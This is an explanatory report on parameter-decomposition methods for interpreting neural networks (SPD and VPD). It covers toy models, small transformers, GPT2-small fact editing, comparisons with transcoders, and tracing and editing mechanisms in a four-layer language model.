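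SPD does not give each feature its own piece of the identity matrix because all five pieces would then have to be active on every input, when two are enough. If the five features point in directions 72 degrees apart, five rank-one matrices that each pass on one feature at full strength add up to 2.5 times the identity. Multiplying each matrix by 0.4 corrects the sum, but then the piece for feature 1 passes on only 40% of that feature, and the other four pieces have to supply the rest.

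One could instead keep the pieces at full strength and add filler equal to −1.5 times the identity. The random masks rule this out, because filler left fully in place would reverse the sign of the feature. Resistance to feature splitting therefore depends on both the masks and the fixed sum.

The two subcomponents that SPD finds for the identity matrix have no separate meaning, since many other pairs have the same sum. They belong together because both are active on nearly every input. This result is good evidence for the argument about linear maps, but weaker evidence about language models, where most of the interesting layers are nonlinear and nobody knows the right number of parts in advance.

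### The corrected output matrix

SPD and APD gave different decompositions of the compressed-computation network, in which 50 neurons handle 100 inputs. Both methods split the matrix leading into the neurons into one part per input. APD also split the matrix leading out of the neurons into about 100 parts, whereas SPD split it into 50 subcomponents, many of which became active at once for a single active input. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that this output matrix is one component of rank 50, which carries whatever the neurons compute back to the rest of the network. They attributed APD's result to a badly chosen k.

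A plausible reason for the output matrix to stay whole is that the 100 inputs produce overlapping patterns in the 50 neurons, so a piece meant for one input would also respond to others. No ReLU follows the output matrix to remove the resulting errors. SPD's parts also matched the original network's use of its neurons more closely than APD's did, and did not carry traces of a second function.

The result still depends on β₃. If it is too small, one input activates many subcomponents of the input matrix. If it is too large, the output matrix splits into roughly one piece per input, much as it did with APD. The researchers could reject that split without relying on their expectations, because the importances fell well below 1 and the reconstruction error was high. They describe β₃ as needing far less precise tuning than k.

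SPD gave similar results when the neurons were spread over several layers. In the two-layer network it found 100 input mechanisms and one output component of rank 50, each spanning both layers. The subcomponents made the neurons' contributions slightly too large, for reasons the team did not understand. The team also tested a new three-layer network, which had 51 neurons in three groups of 17 and 102 functions to compute. APD had struggled with more than two layers, but SPD found 102 input mechanisms and one output component of rank 51. SPD returns only rank-one subcomponents, each within a single matrix, and the team grouped them using the known structure of the task.

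### Doubts about the test network

The doubts about whether the compressed-computation network computes in superposition come from *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, which Jai Bhagat and colleagues posted on LessWrong in June 2025. Heimersheim supervised the project.

They began with the connection that carries the inputs past the neurons to the output. The network's fixed random matrix gives each of the 100 inputs its own direction in a 1,000-dimensional space. These directions are not exactly perpendicular, so each input returns with small amounts of the others mixed in. The neurons therefore have two jobs, computing the ReLUs and compensating for the mixture. Bhagat and colleagues reproduced the network's behaviour with a simpler one trained on the target

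y = ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the matrix M describes the mixing.

A network that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the other 50 has an error of about 0.083 per input. The trained network had an error of about 0.06, which had looked like proof that it computed more functions than it had neurons. But this advantage depended on the mixing, as it was absent at M = 0 and grew almost in proportion to M until M became too large.

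To test whether the mixing only helped training find a solution that would also work without it, Bhagat and colleagues trained a network with the mixing, then removed it and continued training. The error immediately rose to the level of the simple strategy or above. Weights they constructed directly from M, without training, also beat the simple strategy, though by less than the trained network did. The paper version, *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, adds that the neurons' learned directions are concentrated in the subspace associated with M's top 50 eigenvalues. They did not fully work out the trained network's algorithm.

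As with APD, these findings do not show that SPD's decomposition is wrong. But the "ground truth" was the researchers' own expectation about a trained network, and they had been wrong about the output matrix and then about the source of the low error. Matching such an expectation is weaker evidence than a match in the toy model of superposition, where one can check by hand which columns each input needs.

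A better test network would omit the connection that bypasses the neurons and be trained on the fourth power of the errors instead of the square. Such a network does appear to compute in superposition.

### First steps towards transformers

SPD was ultimately meant for language models, but its first tests were all on much simpler networks. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey had already tried a related method on a transformer in April 2025, in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*. Their method decomposes gradients instead of weights. It looks for directions in parameter space so that the gradient for any one input can be rebuilt from only a few of them.

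In November, Christensen and Smith (2025) extended SPD itself in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They pointed out that SPD's importance function scores each word in isolation. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", it may have to give both occurrences of "bank" the same score, though the second matters more for what follows. They added a small attention layer so that the score for one position could depend on other positions.

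Their first test was an induction head, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. They trained a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer on random sequences of 64 tokens. A special token appeared once at a random position and again at the end, and the model had to predict the token that had followed its first appearance. To do this, the model must first record, at the position after the first special token, which token came before. At the final position, it must then use that record to find the earlier position and copy the token there.

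SPD recovered these two steps with 16 subcomponents. Five of the six decomposed matrices needed only one each. The sixth, which carries the identity of the token to be copied, needed 11, presumably because it has to distinguish 128 possible tokens. To check one step directly, Christensen and Smith withheld information about position from the query of the token after the first special token, and its attention to the special token fell from 1.0 to 0.09. The decomposed attention patterns matched the originals less well in the first layer, where the divergence was 0.385, than in the second, where it was 0.002.

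Christensen and Smith also applied SPD to GPT2-small, but only for two sentences: "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". They used a simpler importance function here, without the attention layer, and found 96 active subcomponents, a 99% reduction from the whole model. This leaves almost everything else GPT2-small can do unexplained. They also warn against comparing this figure with pruning results, because an attention head with no active subcomponents still spreads its attention evenly and so still has an effect. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* later described the work as covering a single layer, although Christensen and Smith's training procedure involves several decomposed layers.

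In the first MLP, two subcomponents were active only on the tokens "obe" and "Bryant", and one only on "Woods". Suppressing their directions in the original model made it much less likely to predict the correct sport and had little effect on unrelated facts, including in a check on 100 other sentences. For Bryant, suppressing the directions on both names worked best. The edit affected only the link from athlete to sport, so the model still answered Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf.

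Christensen and Smith took this as evidence that some facts originate in the first MLP, earlier than previous work on editing facts had suggested. In the Bryant example, the model kept the fact when they switched off the whole layer where editing it works best. A fact is therefore not necessarily stored where it can be edited. The result shows that SPD can find useful directions in a real language model, but two examples are weak evidence about how facts are stored in general.

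Most of the model's weights are irrelevant to two sentences, so training on so little data can use the spare room to build a new shortcut, such as a few subcomponents in the last layer that write the right answer directly. To discourage this, Christensen and Smith replaced only a random subset of layers at a time, so that no shortcut could rely on the other layers being replaced too. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, by Vigouroux and Sharkey, later introduced another way to study chosen inputs, with one large catch-all component for all other data.

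### Remaining problems

SPD was more stable than APD, but Goodfire acknowledged that it still had "non-trivial sensitivity" to its settings. In the two- and three-layer networks, results also varied with the random seed, possibly because of unlucky starting values. When the correct decomposition is unknown, researchers need other ways to choose β₃. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest checking that the masked network performs almost as well as the original and that some importances reach 1 on most inputs. Researchers could also insert an identity matrix into a language model and check whether SPD returns it as a single component.

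SPD also lacked a general method for grouping subcomponents into mechanisms. The groups were obvious in the toy networks, but a language model would have many thousands of rank-one subcomponents to group, and no one had yet turned the description-length principle behind APD into a procedure for doing so.

The importance function was another weak point because it used only local information, namely how strongly a subcomponent responded to its input. If later layers use the subcomponent's output on some inputs but not others, this information may not distinguish the two cases, and the function then has to mark the subcomponent as important in both. Christensen and Smith gave the function information from other positions in the text, but not from later layers. The minimality loss also counts subcomponents separately for each matrix, so SPD, like APD, favored mechanisms that fit within a single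 layer.

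## Adversarial Parameter Decomposition of a small language model (2026)

Adversarial Parameter Decomposition was the group's first method to split nearly all the weight matrices of a language model trained on ordinary text. Its abbreviation is VPD, from "adVersarial", because APD was already taken. Bushnaq, Braun, Sharkey and five co-authors, most of them at Goodfire or MATS, published it on 5 May 2026 in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. VPD keeps SPD's rank-one subcomponents and learned importance scores, but also searches during training for the ablations that do the most damage.

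### Why random masks are a weak test

SPD treats subcomponents as unimportant if random partial ablations leave the output roughly unchanged. But large errors can cancel out in a random draw. Suppose 200 supposedly unimportant subcomponents each add 0.1 to an output or subtract 0.1 from it, in equal numbers. Their total is zero whether all are present or all are removed. Multiplying each one by a separate random number between 0 and 1 typically gives an error of about 0.4. An adversary that keeps the 100 positive ones and removes the 100 negative ones gets an error of 10, and random draws would almost never produce that combination.

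The team ran into this weakness when it tried to scale SPD to language models. If training used only random masks, a deliberate search after training could find masks that made the output worse than random.

### What VPD changes

Each of SPD's masks depends on a random number r between 0 and 1. VPD uses the same masks but chooses some of the r values by gradient ascent, moving each one in the direction that increases the output error while keeping it between 0 and 1. Training then adjusts the subcomponents and importance scores to reduce that error. Starting a new search at every training step would take too much compute, so the team carries the r values over from one batch of text to the next and updates them three times per step. Random masks still supply half of the reconstruction loss, mainly to stop training from stalling early on.

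The second change is a penalty on subcomponents that are important too often. A rank-one matrix can still do two unrelated jobs. If two mechanisms write to the same direction, for example, their sum also has rank one. SPD's minimality loss gives no reason to separate them, because one of the two parts would be active whenever the merged one was. The team had noticed subcomponents that seemed to do one job when their activation was positive and another when it was negative. The new penalty is

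L_frequency = (1/N) Σ_c s_c log₂(1 + s_c),

where N is the number of tokens in the batch and s_c is subcomponent c's total importance over the batch, with each score raised to a power p as in SPD. Suppose a merged subcomponent is fully important on eight tokens. Leaving out the factor 1/N, it costs 8 × log₂9, or about 25.4. Two separate subcomponents that are important on four tokens each cost about 18.6 together. The team is not confident that this is the best measure of simplicity.

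The third change is a remainder term for each matrix,

Δ = W − Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ,

which makes the sum exact. The remainder always has an importance of zero, so the masks can remove any amount of it, and a further loss keeps it small. Without these constraints, the remainder could hide part of the network's computation.

VPD also replaces SPD's tiny importance networks, each of which took a single number as input, with one transformer that takes in the activations entering every decomposed matrix at every position in the text. This addresses SPD's problem with subcomponents whose importance depends on later layers. Based on its published dimensions, the transformer has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model being decomposed.

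The team also found that a strong minimality loss had made SPD split one matrix into many spurious pieces. This largely stopped once the masks could no longer go below zero.

### How well the parts reproduce the model

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and the team trained it on the Pile, a large public collection of text. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million of the parameters, and left out the tables that convert tokens to activations and back. VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents. At the end, 9,972 were still "alive", meaning their average importance was above one in a million. On average, about 205 had nonzero importance at each token.

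The table shows the model's loss on new text when only some of the weights are present. Every row except the first leaves out the remainder terms.

| Weights present | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
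| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

"Pretraining compute recovered" compares each loss with the original model's loss during training. A figure of 11.8% means the reduced model is as good as the original was after 11.8% of its training. The percentages fall steeply because the loss improves only slightly late in training. Even a 0.01 rise in loss lowers the compute recovered by almost a fifth.

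The important subcomponents therefore capture much of what the model learned early in training but miss many of its later refinements. For comparison, an SAE with 16 million units recovered 10% when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. The team warns that such comparisons assume the two models were trained with similar efficiency.

The adversarial test is harder. It measures the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and masked models' predicted probabilities, which is zero if the probabilities are identical.

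| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |
| All decomposed weights set to zero | 67.2 |

After 20 steps of the search, the model's text still makes some sense. After 160 steps, the ablations selected by the search wreck the output, even though they affect only weights that VPD had marked as unimportant.

The team argues that complete robustness would be the wrong goal because it would rule out some good decompositions. In theories of superposition, a network's unused circuits each add a little noise, and most of it cancels, like the 200 contributions in the illustration. An adversary that could choose which noise to keep on each input would break the output, even though the network was not using those circuits.

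To avoid this, the evaluation uses one r value per subcomponent for a whole batch of text. A mask that does damage on many inputs at once is more likely to expose a systematic fault. Such a mask is also a more realistic danger, because someone who removes a model's knowledge of biology, for instance, applies the same ablation to every later input.

However, the figures in the table come from this restricted adversary, which had to use one set of masks for 128 passages of 512 tokens each. Noise in individual inputs is therefore unlikely to explain the whole failure. The team suspects that much greater robustness is possible.

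The team wants robustness to ablations so that explanations of single inputs can add up to an explanation of the model. If one set of subcomponents explains the output on one input and another set explains the output on a second, a network with both sets should work on both inputs. The team has no precise threshold for how much robustness is enough, but suggests requiring enough for the ablations that people would realistically perform.

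### Comparison with transcoders

The team compared VPD with per-layer transcoders and with cross-layer transcoders, whose units write to several layers. They replaced all four MLPs together and measured how much the loss rose. When each method was trained in its standard way, VPD raised the loss less for the same number of active parts. This held for three ways of counting parts, which matters because subcomponents and transcoder units are different kinds of object.

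VPD had an advantage in this comparison because it learns to match the model's final output, while transcoders normally learn to match each layer's activations. The team therefore retrained the transcoders to match the final output as well. Some received the original model's activations as input to each layer, and others received activations that included the errors of earlier replacements. The next table gives the rise in loss for per-layer transcoders and VPD.

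| Method | Tested on original activations | Tested with earlier errors included |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

VPD no longer beats the best transcoders under the conditions they were trained for, but it does much better when the conditions change. This is probably because these transcoders learned to compensate for each other's errors, which helps the final output without describing what each MLP does. Transcoders trained one layer at a time were less fragile, but the loss still rose by 0.56 to 0.99 when all four were used together.

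To compare how easy the parts are to interpret, the team gave a language model several passages that activated a part and one that did not, and asked it to find the intruder. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. When importances below 0.1 were ignored, VPD scored about as well as transcoders with standard training and better than those trained on the final output. Including them made its score much worse. Ignoring them seems reasonable, since it raises the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95.

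VPD also showed little sign of feature splitting. When the team increased the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000, whereas the number of live transcoder units grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. (The subcomponent count is lower than 9,972 because it uses a different definition of "alive".)

Although the number of subcomponents is stable, VPD finds different ones from run to run. The team repeated the decomposition with different random seeds and matched each subcomponent to its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the writing directions and 0.52 for the reading directions, but only 0.28 for the complete rank-one matrices. Standard per-layer transcoders scored 0.81, while those trained on the final output scored 0.44. The team thinks a network may have many equally faithful decompositions.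 If so, any one set of VPD subcomponents is a useful description of the network but not a unique list of its mechanisms.

### Attention to recent tokens

VPD can decompose attention layers the same way it decomposes MLPs, which has been difficult for activation-based methods. The clearest example is its decomposition of how the model attends to the tokens it has just read.

An attention head computes a query for the current token and a key for each earlier one. The better the two match, the higher the score, and the more information moves from the earlier position to the current one. Since VPD splits both the query matrix and the key matrix, it also splits the score into contributions from pairs of subcomponents:

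score = Σ_q Σ_k a_q × s_qk(τ) × a_k.

Here a_q is how strongly the current token activates query subcomponent q, a_k is how strongly the earlier token activates key subcomponent k, and s_qk(τ) is how well the two subcomponents match when the tokens are τ positions apart. Each head has its own values of s.

In the model's second layer, VPD found 15 live query subcomponents and 48 live key subcomponents. One query subcomponent was important on 96.7% of tokens and one key subcomponent on 99.8%. In several of the layer's six heads, these two match strongly at short distances and weakly or negatively at longer ones. Together they should therefore direct attention to recent tokens, almost regardless of what those tokens are.

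Two tests support this. The team ablated the layer's query subcomponents one at a time, and only ablating this one greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. They also subtracted the pair's contribution from the scores, which removed attention to the recent past in every head where it had been moderate or strong.

Interpretability researchers often attribute this behaviour to a single "previous-token head". This layer has such a head, which places around 60% of its attention on the preceding token, and the pair's weights are largest in that head. But the pair also produces the behaviour in other heads, so studying each head separately would split a single mechanism into several. The heads seem to read mostly different information from the recent tokens, which may be why the model uses more than one, though the evidence for this is weak.

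The same query subcomponent also works with a second key subcomponent, which is important on about 16% of tokens, mainly punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pair matches best at longer distances and directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text.

### Tracing a single prediction

The team also traced how the model predicts particular words. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find the subcomponents behind this prediction, the team kept the decomposition fixed and trained new importance scores for this one prompt, using both random and adversarial masks. They then used gradients to estimate how much each remaining subcomponent influences the others.

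This left 150 subcomponents. The strongest path carries information about femaleness from "princess" to the next position through attention in the last layer. Ablating one subcomponent on this path makes "his" the most likely word. A second path responds to the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely.

The team repeated the search without random or adversarial masks and found only six subcomponents, almost exactly the main parts of these two paths. Those six alone give "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the full model, and they also predict "her" after "The lady lost". However, adversarially ablating the other subcomponents reduces the probability to below 0.0005, compared with 0.443 for the 150-part version under adversarial masks. The six can produce the right word, but they do not suppress the parts of the model that would predict other words.

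The same thing happened with a prompt about a prince and one about closing a bracket. The team concludes that many circuits published by other researchers are probably incomplete too, because the methods that found them did not test for harmful combinations. Three short prompts in one small model are limited evidence for such a broad claim, but other researchers could apply the test to their own circuits.

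Even the larger graphs are incomplete explanations. They show how strongly one subcomponent influences another, but not how to calculate the second from the first, so nobody could compute the model's output from the graph alone. To do that, researchers would also need to describe how subcomponents interact in the MLP neurons, which the team has only begun to study.

### Editing the model by hand

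If subcomponents are real mechanisms, changing one should change a specific behaviour. To test this, the team edited a subcomponent in the third layer that is active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)" and rarely elsewhere. They kept the direction it reads from and replaced the direction it writes to with the one that makes the model predict the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

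For comparison, the team trained LoRA adapters, small low-rank additions to the same matrix, to make the same change. They measured side effects as the KL divergence from the original model, both on the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon and across the whole dataset. An adapter trained on 10 examples had a better trade-off than the manual edit near emoticons but a worse one across the dataset. With 947 examples, the adapter was better on both measures.

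The manual edit needed no training, and Goodfire's *Paper Summary* presents it as evidence that VPD finds real computational machinery. The edit shows that one subcomponent can control a narrow behaviour, but the team picked emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to them, and describes the example as cherry-picked. For now, manual editing is probably most useful when labelled examples are scarce or when someone needs to know exactly what an edit changed.

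### Grouping the subcomponents

Unlike SPD, VPD also has a procedure for grouping subcomponents into larger components. It uses the description-length principle from APD. Every subcomponent starts in its own group, and the procedure merges two groups at a time until one is left, usually choosing one of the pairs that shorten the description most. The team then goes back to the point where merging stopped being worthwhile.

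The procedure compares importances only at the same position in the text, so it can miss a mechanism whose parts work at different positions, such as the query and key of an induction head. The team did not carefully tune the setting that controls group size, and rarely used the groups because individual subcomponents were usually clear enough.

### Scale and outside criticism

The main practical question is whether VPD will work on larger models. Each new model usually requires retuning the minimality loss and two learning rates. The decomposition also probably took more computation than training the original model, because it processed about a quarter as much text but used an importance network much larger than the model. Even in this small model, the team thinks the decomposition of the second layer may be "somewhat pathological". That layer has only 848 live subcomponents, compared with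 1,943 to 3,709 in the others.

The October 2026 version of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* still gives 67 million parameters as the scale reached. *Weights Read and Write Features*, published in September 2026, calls the four-layer network a toy model and reports that decompositions of larger models are uninterpretable and poor for editing. It proposes a rival method that ties the weight components to activations, which partly reverses the group's move away from activations after LIB. Goodfire also expects VPD to need further changes before it works at scale, but thinks later versions will resemble the current one.

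### Is full explanation the right goal?

Goodfire ultimately wants to understand networks well enough to design them intentionally, and the VPD team hopes to combine explanations of single predictions into one of the whole model. Other interpretability researchers have more immediate goals. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda described his team's move towards tasks that it can test on current models and that bear on safety problems. One of his examples was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises that it is being evaluated.

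VPD is a long way from helping with tasks of that kind. It needed 150 subcomponents to account for one pronoun in a very small model, and that account was still incomplete, so a full explanation of a leading model looks far off. The argument for continuing is that partial explanations can be badly misleading. The six-part account of "her" was simple, made sense and worked on a new prompt, and only the adversarial test showed how much it had left out.
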